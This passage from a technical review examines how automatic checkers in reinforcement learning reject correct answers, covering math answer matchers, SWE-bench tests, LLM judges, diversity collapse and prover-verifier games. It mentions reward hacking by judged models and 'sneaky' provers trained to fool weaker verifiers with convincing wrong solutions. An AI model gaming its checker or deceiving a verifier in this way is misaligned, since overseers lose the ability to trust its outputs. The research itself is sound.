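Math-Verify's default setting moves from third place to first. Whitespace and punctuation account for 93% of its failures, and Xin concludes that the main problem is text cleanup, which is easy to fix, rather than mathematical parsing. But the 93% depends on how many variants of each kind the audit generated. The default setting rejected whitespace and punctuation variants at about the same rate as variants of sets (37.2% and 37.5%).

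The rates for each form are more useful than the totals for predicting which forms will become rarer. The text normaliser rejected 25.4% of the variants that exchanged fractions and decimals and 35.1% of those that rewrote square roots. Math-Verify's default setting accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions, including the kind in the 12/36 example, while the cascade returned no verdict on any of them. A model trained against the normaliser would therefore lose reward for forms that Math-Verify accepts, and for some sets, a model trained against Math-Verify would lose reward for forms that the normaliser accepts. Even the two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs for which both returned one.

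These checkers are ordinary programs that normally give the same answer the same verdict every time. A 37.5% rejection rate for sets therefore means that some ways of writing a set always fail and others always pass, not that each set has a 37.5% chance of rejection. Training could completely eliminate the ways that always fail. The overall error rate would hardly show this, because sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the answers in the collections that Xin used. The audit had to add 2,000 synthetic answers for the same reason.

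The audit doesn't measure how often models write the rejected forms. The effect of rejecting a full stop after an answer, for example, depends on how often the model adds one. Mechanical rewriting also can't easily produce differences in wording, which were the most common cause of error in Xu and colleagues' audit of real answers.

### Program tests

A software test can reject a working solution because it differs from the one the test's author had in mind. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model changes the code, and the checker runs tests based on the original developers' fix.

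In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped relying on this benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found that 59.4% had tests that reject working solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If none of the other 362 tasks had this fault, the share would be 82 of 500, or about 16%. Both percentages are shares of tasks, and the audit didn't estimate what proportion of working solutions the tests reject.

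Which solutions the tests reject matters more here than how many they reject. If a test calls a helper function by name, it fails every solution that gives the function another name or doesn't use one. The solutions that pass resemble the original developers' fix. Some of the required details may be conventional, but others are arbitrary choices that a model could match only by chance unless it had seen the fix.

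Xin cites a measurement by Rajan that the same benchmark's tests also accept incorrect changes for 28.5% of its tasks. A developer can't correct both faults by making the tests stricter or looser overall, because a test suite can require a particular function name and still miss a bug in what the function does.

### Model judges and difficult problems

Judges based on language models can read answers in any form, so they avoid many of the matchers' errors, but they make different ones. Xin cites a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who found that rule-based checkers fail through brittle parsing and model-based ones through reward hacking. But model judges also reject correct answers, and in a different pattern from the matchers.

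Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 language models both to write answers and to judge them. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 general-knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning questions. A judge saw a question and a proposed solution, but not the reference answer. The researchers separately checked whether each final answer was right by comparing it with the reference answer, using several matchers. For mathematics, they also used two more language models to catch correct answers the matchers had missed. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

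In all three subjects, judges accepted correct answers less often as the problems became harder, so their false negatives are systematic. Their ability to reject wrong answers showed no consistent relation to difficulty.

In one example, the judge rejected a correct answer because its own solution was wrong. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour. The bags match again if Bob returns either of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model gave this answer with a correct argument, but the judge, GPT-4o, calculated 1/5 and marked it wrong.

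Zhou and colleagues suggest that the trend arises partly because judges tend to work out their own answer for comparison, and that answer is more likely to be wrong on harder problems.

A judge that accepts an answer only if it matches its own accepts a correct answer with probability s, where s is the probability that the judge solves the problem correctly. It also rejects most wrong answers to problems with many possible answers, because two wrong answers rarely coincide. It would look strict and reliable, but it would reject most correct answers to any problem it usually gets wrong, so a generator that became better than the judge would get little reward for the improvement.

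On multiple-choice questions, the same method can do worse than a coin toss. If there are three options and the judge picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer. If the wrong answers are evenly split between the two wrong options, it also accepts half of them. Its average accuracy on correct and wrong answers is then 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues found accuracy below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions and give this explanation.

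Some of the rejections in this study may not be errors in the ordinary sense. The researchers called a response correct if its final answer was right, but they told the judge to look for any mistakes in the response, so a judge that rejected a lucky guess was counted as wrong. Lucky guesses make up a larger share of right answers when problems are hard. For example, if a model can work out the answers to 5% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, more than four fifths of its right answers are guesses. If it can work out 90%, fewer than 3% are. Lucky guesses can't explain the whole trend, since mathematics problems with open answers show it too, but they probably exaggerate it on multiple-choice questions.

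### What rejecting hard answers does to a training set

Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of correct answers to hard and easy problems, and a judge accepts half of the answers to hard problems and nearly all of the answers to easy ones. By the selection formula, hard problems supply about a third of the training data.

Unlike the shift from decimals to fractions, this one doesn't have to compound, because the developer chooses the problems and can pose the same ones in the next round or draw more answers to the hard ones. Extra draws help only if the judge accepts some correct answers to each problem. If the judge treats a wrong answer to a problem as the correct one, it will tend to reject every correct answer, as in the resampling example where a checker failed on 40% of problems. Zhou and colleagues found that acceptance of correct answers varied more among hard problems than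 among easy ones, which suggests that extra draws would help with some hard problems more than others.

On problems of medium difficulty, judges that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy (the average of accuracy on correct answers and accuracy on wrong ones) levelled off at about 65%, even though some judges were much better at solving problems than others.

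Judges accepted slightly more of the correct answers from strong generators than from weak ones, but also many more of the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The errors that result from using stronger generators are therefore mostly false positives. This part of the study used only problems that every generator solved at least once, so it provides little evidence about valid answers to problems that only a strong generator can solve.

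### Newer judges

Most of the models in that study are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger, but some of the findings held for the study's stronger judges. Zhou and colleagues repeated the difficulty test with two models that reason at length before giving a verdict and with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. All three accepted correct answers less often when the problems were harder. The trend also persisted when the researchers changed the judge's instructions.

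Difficulty in this study is relative to the models tested, so the problems that caused trouble in 2025 may cause none now. If judges reject correct answers partly because they can't solve the problem themselves, a stronger judge should make fewer such errors on those problems and make them on harder ones instead. The risk would then depend on whether a generator works on problems that its judge can't solve.

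Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested judges on harder material and had human experts decide what was correct. They gave 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 solutions. Most are proofs and other open-ended answers, with no short final answer to compare. Fifty-two annotators spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps, including three rounds of review. A step counted as correct only if it was right and sufficiently justified.

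The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct. The percentages they report correspond to 42 correct solutions and 158 incorrect ones.

| Judge | Flawless solutions rejected (of 42) | Flawed solutions accepted (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 126 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 132 |

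The weaker judges in this table hardly ever rejected correct work, because they accepted almost everything. A low false negative rate can therefore mean that a judge is failing to check anything. The earlier finding that judges reject correct answers to hard problems probably differs because of the kind of task. When a problem has a short answer, a judge that can't solve it can still produce an answer and reject whatever differs from it. With a proof, the judge has nothing to compare, so it accepts any step in which it can't find a fault.

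Among the judges that caught most errors, GPT-5 rejected 14% of the flawless solutions and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 19%. There were only 42 flawless solutions, so this is a difference of two solutions. Three other tests suggest what kind of errors these rejections are.

GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of the correct steps across all 200 solutions. If its mistakes were independent across steps, it would accept only about 59% of flawless nine-step solutions, but it accepted 86%. Its false rejections are therefore concentrated, either in a few of the flawless solutions or in solutions that also contain a real error. Errors concentrated in particular solutions would be harder to fix by resampling than scattered ones.

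Many training systems use reward models to score each step automatically, and those tested rejected a far larger share of correct work than GPT-5 did. The best known, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, accepted 55.6% of flawless solutions, and Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 17.7%. These figures are rough because they seem to rest on only about 18 flawless solutions.

Newer judges also give inconsistent verdicts on the same solution. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) studies a method that collects three separate verdicts from a judge on the reasoning in a solution. A strict rule accepts the solution only if all three verdicts are favorable, and a lenient rule accepts it if at least one is. On control solutions, which the researchers had left unedited, the strict rule rejected 7.1 percentage points more than the lenient rule with the judge V4-Flash and 18.2 points more with Qwen3.6. These differences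 are the shares of control solutions that received one or two favorable verdicts but not three, because the judge gave conflicting verdicts or sometimes failed to reach one.

This part of a judge's error behaves more like random error, and a developer can reduce it by taking the majority of several verdicts. Requiring unanimous approval increases it. If a judge has a 95% chance of approving a correct solution on each independent run, it will approve that solution on all of three runs only 86% of the time. Correct solutions that the judge rejects every time remain a systematic error under either rule.

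### Is judging easier than solving?

Many developers use models as judges, assuming that checking a solution is easier than finding one. If that were generally true, a judge could accurately grade answers from a somewhat better generator, and false negatives on hard problems would be a minor concern.

Pandit and colleagues offer some support for the assumption, though their comparison favours judging. They had three models judge their own solutions, and compared the share of steps each model solved correctly with the share it judged as the experts did. The second share was higher on most problems. But a model that calls every step correct agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are correct, so without checking anything, it scores the same at judging as at solving. If it also catches even a few errors, its judging score is higher.

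*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports the opposite result. Across several benchmarks and model families, language models were often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks, which included multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The two results use different measures and need not conflict, but neither justifies assuming that a judge will recognise correct work beyond its own ability.

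### Do judges penalise unusual answers?

The audits give limited support to the assumption, used in the theory section's worked examples, that a checker accepts conventional answers more often than unconventional ones. Matchers reject unexpected notation, and some program tests reject solutions that differ from the original developers' fix. It is less clear that model judges reject correct reasoning because it is unusual.

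The most direct evidence in these audits concerns whether judges favor familiar reasoning. Pandit and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted its own correct steps more often, though by a smaller margin. A model may more easily follow arguments like those it would write. But the two models solved different problems and wrote steps of different length and difficulty, which could account for some of the gap. Also, a solution that is unfamiliar to Gemini may be conventional to a mathematician.

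Two other studies deal with tasks that have many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues had many people rate each answer to open-ended requests. Reward models and model judges agreed less well with the human ratings when people's tastes differed, even for answers of similar overall quality. This shows that automatic scores represent divided opinion poorly, but it doesn't by itself show that they score unusual answers lower.

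*Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues in the same year, bears more directly on unusual answers. The researchers examined the human ratings from which developers build reward models. Between answers rated equally correct, people tended to prefer the one that a language model found more probable before any training on human preferences. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and describe it as an addition to the reward:

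r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p(y),

where r_true is the answer's real quality, p(y) is its probability under the original model, and α measures the strength of the bias. Under the KL penalty described earlier, with strength β, answers of equal real quality end up with probabilities proportional to

p(y)^(1 + α/β).

If α equals β, training squares the original probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. A mix of 70% conventional and 30% unconventional answers becomes about 84% and 16%, even though all the answers are equally good. A weaker penalty makes the effect stronger. This differs from a fixed acceptance rate because unusual answers lose reward just for being improbable, whatever form they take.

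Whether a judge is wrong to mark down an unfamiliar output depends on the task. If the task is to decide whether a proof or a program is correct, marking down a correct one for being unfamiliar is a false negative. If someone asks for a short poem, a low score for an unusual one isn't a false negative, because a reader can prefer familiar poems without being mistaken. The developer may even want the model to follow typical tastes. In both cases, the less typical outputs become rarer.

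To isolate that kind of error, an auditor would need several correct solutions to the same problem, written equally clearly but using methods that differ in how common they are. Zhou and colleagues and Pandit and colleagues showed that judges reject correct work and that difficulty matters, but neither group sorted correct solutions by method, so neither measured the effect of an unusual one.

### What fixed outputs cannot show

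An audit of existing outputs can miss kinds of answer that earlier checks have made rare. The model that wrote the answers for Xu and colleagues was trained on outputs from DeepSeek's reasoning model, which was itself trained against answer matchers. If that training had eliminated some form of correct answer, the form would hardly appear in the audit, and the matcher would seem more accurate than it is. Xin's constructed answers avoid this problem because they don't depend on what any model writes.

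Rates measured during training are also hard to interpret. In the runs by Xu and colleagues, false negatives remained at about 20% of all answers, but the models may still have learned to avoid some of the matcher's errors. For example, if 40% of a model's answers are correct at first and the checker rejects half of those, false negatives are 20% of all answers. If 80% are correct later and the checker rejects a quarter of those, the share is still 20%, although the false negative rate has halved. The researchers also report that the share of questions with at least one false negative rose throughout training, to about half, and suggest that the models were exploring new formats. That share is cumulative, so it could only rise or stay level.

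Researchers can't predict from an audit how a model will respond to rejection. The model might change only its notation or give up a method altogether, and the false negative rate could be the same in either case.

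## Experiments with faultless checkers: narrowing that false negatives do not explain

Training can reduce the variety of a model's answers even with a perfect checker, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts. The model writes its common correct answers more often than its rare ones, so it earns rewards for them more often. A loss of variety after training is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a faulty checker.

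### How equal rewards widen a lead

If every correct answer earns a reward of 1, the reward doesn't determine how a model should divide its attempts among several correct answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a model that always gives the same correct answer earns as much as one that varies its answers among all the correct ones.

The training procedure then decides the mix. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the group-based method that DeepSeek popularised. In each group of K answers, every correct one gets the same positive advantage, A⁺. If two correct answers have probabilities π₁ and π₂, one update changes the logarithm of their ratio by an average of

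η A⁺ K (π₁ − π₂),

where η is the learning rate. The more common answer therefore gains on the other, and gains faster as its lead grows. If an answer's probability is far below 1/K, the model rarely writes it during training, so it rarely earns any reward.

For example, suppose a model gives a conventional correct answer to a question 28% of the time, an unconventional correct answer 12% of the time and a wrong answer the other 60% of the time. Its correct answers are in the same 70:30 mix as in the earlier examples, and the checker is perfect. If training adjusts a separate score for each of the three answers in small steps, the mix at each level of accuracy is as follows.

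| Accuracy | Unconventional share of correct answers | Unconventional correct answers as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.0% | 12.0% |
| 60% | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| 80% | 19.8% | 15.9% |
| 90% | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| 99% | 6.0% | 5.9% |

At first the unconventional answer becomes more common, because both correct answers replace the wrong one. Later the conventional answer displaces the unconventional one.

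This result depends on the update rule as well as the reward. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses an idealised rule, natural policy gradient, which multiplies each strategy's probability by a factor that depends only on its average reward. Two strategies with the same average reward keep their original odds relative to each other, so the second column of the table would stay at 30% under this rule. The formula from Lochab and colleagues is also idealised because it ignores that different answers share parameters in a neural network.

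Chance can also start the narrowing. In a small simulation by Lochab and colleagues, several correct answers began with equal probabilities, but training concentrated on whichever one happened to come up more often in the early samples. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar collapse onto a single choice when there is no KL penalty.

### Losing answers and losing problems

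A model that settles on one of several correct answers to a problem still solves it, so accuracy can rise while variety falls, as in the table above. Pass@k falls only if the model becomes less likely to solve some problems in k attempts.

Liu proves that this can't happen if the model learns each problem separately and training follows the exact average update. In practice, problems share strategies. Suppose strategy A solves nine problems in ten, strategy B solves only the tenth, and the model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%, and it solves nearly every problem within 16 attempts. If training raises the use of A to 99%, pass@1 rises to 89%, but the chance of solving the tenth problem in 16 attempts falls to 15%, which lowers overall pass@16 to about 91%.

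Liu generalises this. If each strategy is the only one that solves some problem, every update that raises pass@1 makes some problem harder to solve. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model solves, but the theorem assumes a fixed list of strategies. It would not apply to a model that learned a new strategy during training, or to one with a single strategy at least as good as the others on every problem.

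### Base models that overtake trained ones

Much of the debate over whether RLVR adds abilities is a response to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

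The checkers in this study were answer matchers and program tests, so false negatives may have contributed to the narrowing. They could also have skewed the later comparison, because the base models often ignored the expected format and a matcher that missed their correct answers would have understated their lead. Lucky guesses would have overstated it, because a model with more varied wrong answers is more likely to reach a short correct answer by chance in hundreds of attempts. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing therefore explains little of the result on GSM8K, though the check covered few problems.

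Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, counted the questions each model gained and lost through training. A question is gained if only the trained model solved it within a fixed number of attempts, and lost if only the starting model did. In most of the comparisons below, each model had 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, but OLMo-2-1B had 256.

| Trained model | Questions | Gained | Lost |
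|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 3,404 | 48 | 175 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1,547 | 83 | 104 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3,404 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 3,404 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,950 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,950 | 16 | 23 |

ProRL lost the ability to solve more than three times as many questions as it gained, although its developers had argued that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. Its gains were mostly outside mathematics. Some gains and losses are due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one sample and not in another. The gap between losses and gains is small enough to be chance for Phi-4, but not for ProRL.

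The losses also depend on the training method. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same data both by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and by reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the reinforcement-trained model was ahead with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%. With 256 attempts, it solved 55.1% of the problems, compared with 63.2% for the base model and 66.9% for the fine-tuned one.

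Wu and colleagues also report that trained models' final answers became more concentrated. This is weak evidence of reduced variety among correct solutions, because the measure includes wrong answers. On a question with one right answer, a model that becomes more accurate automatically scores as less varied.

### Is the loss a limit or a result of overtraining?

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the inference that RLVR adds no abilities. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't raise its pass@256. That training can still narrow the model's answers in ways that make it worse at other problems.

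Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Most of this loss of coverage therefore came with almost no gain in accuracy, and stopping earlier would have avoided it.

Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. This is weak evidence of new ability, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. They found stronger evidence when they updated the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult test sets.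 Updating on problems the model could already solve lowered pass@256, and the decline was larger the more often the model had solved them.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also attributes the loss to problems that the base model rarely answers correctly. In its simplified model, training can settle on a wrong approach before sampling a correct one.

These results show that common training recipes can reduce coverage, but they do not show that reinforcement learning necessarily does. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained in much larger runs would eventually overtake the base model.

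### Theorem proving, where the checker makes almost no errors

Formal proofs give a cleaner test, because Lean accepts any valid proof it has time to check. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) used GRPO to train a theorem-proving model on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. More than 99.5% of the attempts fitted within the limit of 512 tokens (short pieces of text), so cutting off longer ones can have caused few false negatives.

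On 200 other theorems, the trained model did much better than the base model with up to 16 attempts, but worse with several hundred. To find out why, He and colleagues took the first 800 training theorems and ranked each theorem's 32 proofs by their probability under the base model. They then checked whether training had made each correct proof more likely. It usually had for proofs that were already likely, but almost never for the least likely ones. The theory predicts this pattern, and false negatives can't explain it.

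The ranking doesn't show that training eliminated unusual methods. A proof's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long proof by a familiar method can rank below a short proof by an unfamiliar one.

He and colleagues reduced the bias by cutting the reward for correct proofs by up to a quarter, with larger cuts for proofs the model was already more likely to produce. They also strengthened the KL penalty. In one pass through the training theorems, the best version of this method proved 8,065, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the base model. Strengthening the KL penalty alone prevented the decline at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement over the base model.

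### Rejection sampling favours easy problems

Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model only on accepted answers, can favour easy problems even with a perfect checker. Suppose a developer draws 100 answers to each of three problems, which the model solves 80%, 20% and 1% of the time. A perfect checker keeps about 80, 20 and 1 of them, so the hardest problem supplies about 1% of the training data and has a 37% chance of supplying none.

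A judge that rejects correct answers to hard problems has a similar effect, so the dataset alone can't show whether the judge was at fault. An auditor would have to regrade the rejected answers.

Limiting the number of accepted answers per problem, as Singh and colleagues did with a limit of ten, reduces the imbalance. In this example, that limit leaves about 10, 10 and 1 accepted answers, so the hardest problem supplies about 5% of the data. The developer would need about 1,000 draws to get ten correct answers to that problem.

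A similar imbalance can develop during reinforcement learning as the model improves. In the run by Chen and colleagues, problems that the model solved at least seven times in eight went from 16.0% to 64.3% of the training weight.

### Training towards a chosen mix

Developers can instead specify the mix of answers they want. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) sets a target distribution, p(y), by applying the selection formula once to the base model's answers. The target excludes rejected answers and keeps accepted ones in their original proportions.

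Ordinary RLVR with a weak KL penalty has nearly the same ideal target. But a neural network can usually only approximate that target, and Dymetman shows that a weak penalty then favours approximations with too little variety. In one example, the first candidate gives valid outputs 93% of the time and keeps them in nearly their original proportions. The second is valid 98% of the time but gives the same output 88% of the time. If the penalty is weak enough, training favours the second, because the gain in validity outweighs the loss of variety.

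The method that Kruszewski and colleagues propose, α-DPG, rewards an answer according to how far the current model underuses it. The reward is

(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

with an upper limit of 10, where π(y) is the current model's probability of writing the answer and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose the target mix is 70:30 but the model, now always correct, has drifted to 90:10. With α at 0, the overused answer earns −0.22 and the underused one earns +2. With α at 0.999, both earn almost exactly 0, while a wrong answer would earn −1. The method then hardly distinguishes between correct answers, much like ordinary reinforcement learning.

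Low values of α also counteract the bias towards easy problems. The target probabilities add up to one for every problem, so each problem has equal weight, no matter how rarely the base model solves it. But the method still needs at least one correct answer to learn from.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on the base model that He and colleagues had used, with a similar set of theorems, again using 200 for testing.

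| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with smaller rewards for likely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

At 256 attempts, GRPO proves 11 fewer theorems than the base model, while the best α-DPG result is only four more. With α at 0.9, α-DPG does about as well as the simpler adjustment by He and colleagues. Its main advantage is that a developer can adjust the trade-off with one setting. The evidence comes from one base model and one kind of task.

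α-DPG doesn't protect valid answers that a checker rejects. Their target probability is zero, so training removes them along with the wrong ones.

### A test that would separate the causes

Researchers could measure how much of the narrowing comes from false negatives by training the same model twice on the same problems by the same method. One run would use a faultless checker. The other would add to that checker a rule that rejects a recognisable kind of valid answer, such as proofs that use a particular lemma. The researchers would then grade both models with the faultless checker and compare the mix of correct answers to each problem. A third run, with random rejections at the same overall rate, would show the effect of fewer rewards alone.

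Runs with perfect and faulty checkers should be compared at equal accuracy, since variety falls as accuracy rises even with a perfect checker. In the example at the start of this section, the unconventional share of correct answers falls from 30% to 15.4% with a perfect checker by the time the model reaches 90% accuracy. If the checker rejects every unconventional answer, the share falls to 5.2% at the same accuracy. Of this 24.8-point fall, 14.6 points would have occurred with a perfect checker, though someone who saw only the second run might attribute all of it to the checker's errors.

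Egashira and colleagues come close to this design. They trained models on arithmetic tasks with a clean checker and several deliberately faulty ones, including one that systematically rejected some valid answers. Gupta and Joshi compare this experiment with 15 others on training under checker errors, but they list results only for accuracy, reward and reward hacking. Those results can't show how much of any change in the mix of correct solutions came from the rejections.

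## Experiments that train a model to convince a weaker checker

Some researchers train a model to write only what a weaker model can confirm. They expect AI systems to produce work that people can't easily check, and they want to make that work easier to check. They partly intend for correct but obscure work to be rejected, because rejection teaches the stronger model to write differently. But the same training can also remove correct solutions that the researchers didn't mean to lose.

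### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method as a game between two neural networks. The verifier, which has limited abilities, is trained to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The more capable prover is trained to make the verifier answer yes, whether or not that is correct. Their objectives therefore align when the true answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

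The researchers wanted the verifier to satisfy versions of completeness and soundness. Completeness here means that some prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and soundness means that no prover can convince it of a false one.

Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information. Suppose half of the claims are true. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". An informative prover would make the verifier certain of "no" on the false half, where the loss has no upper limit. An uninformative prover leaves the verifier at 50%, for a loss of only 0.69 per claim. If the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can give the right answer and ignore the prover. If both commit at the same time, a good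 protocol is an equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by changing strategy alone, but a protocol in which the verifier ignores every message is also an equilibrium. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first and the question comes afterwards, every equilibrium has both properties.

In one test, the prover saw a 10-by-10 image containing a small plus sign in one of two colours, while the verifier could look at only part of it. The prover learned to send the location of the plus sign, and the verifier learned to check the colour there. If the colour was wrong, the prover sent the location of the most misleading patch instead. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover against it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of the false ones. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer,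 rejected none of the false claims.

Each true claim in this test had essentially one valid proof, so the variety of valid proofs could not shrink. Written solutions to mathematics problems can vary much more.

### From yes-or-no questions to written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the game to language models. The prover is a large model that writes a solution to a problem, ending in an answer. The verifier is a smaller model that scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles. A helpful prover should convince the verifier with correct solutions, and a sneaky prover should convince it with wrong ones.

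Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z to problem x has the right final answer and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. For a helpful prover h, the definitions of completeness and soundness given earlier become:

- **Completeness:** for every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover s in the same family of models and every problem x, if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

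Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this definition of completeness also requires the prover to be correct. A prover that gets some problems wrong fails it, even if the verifier accepts every correct solution the prover writes. Their own definition requires only that the verifier accept correct solutions. Under both definitions, a solution with the right final answer counts as correct even if its reasoning is faulty.

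Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are in an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. The theorem requires the prover's reward to be higher for any solution that fits its assigned role than for any that doesn't, and to rise with the verifier's score among solutions that fit. In theory, then, a helpful prover always gets a higher reward for a right answer than for a wrong one, however unconvincing the right one is.

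To prove that an equilibrium has both properties, the researchers rule out each way it could fail:

1. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a right answer.
2. If the verifier gave less than full marks to one of the helpful prover's correct solutions, the verifier could reduce its own error.
3. If the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover could earn more by writing that solution.

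The proof assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution, and that a perfect verifier is available. The last assumption leaves out the verifier's weakness, and that weakness is the reason for the game. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't exactly match the theory and that training may not find an equilibrium.

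The theorem also allows many false negatives, because completeness covers only the solutions the helpful prover writes. If a problem has ten correct solutions and the verifier accepts only the one the helpful prover always writes, neither player can do better by changing strategy.

### One round of training

The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and added about 100,000 examples that they generated with ChatGPT. They trained the verifier on half of the problems and the prover on the other half. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

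One round goes as follows:

1. The researchers train a fresh copy of the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones to the same problem. The solutions come from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers right and wrong.
2. They train a fresh copy of the prover by reinforcement learning. Each problem comes with a randomly assigned role, and the reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the answer fits the role.
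3. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
4. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

A trick that fools one verifier therefore becomes an example of a wrong solution for the next. This should make later verifiers harder to fool, but they may also give lower scores to correct solutions that resemble the trick.

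### The reward that the experiment used

The reward that Kirchner and colleagues found most effective breaks the first condition of their theorem. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and the training program subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. Call the result V′. In the helpful role, the reward is

- V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer is right
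- −V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer is wrong
- −1 if V′ is zero or below, whether or not the answer is right.

In the sneaky role, the first two cases swap. The table below shows a batch of four solutions by a helpful prover. The last column is each solution's reward minus the batch average of −0.3, which shows roughly which solutions training reinforces.

| Solution | V′ | Reward | Reward relative to average |
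|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| Wrong but mildly convincing | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 | −0.7 |
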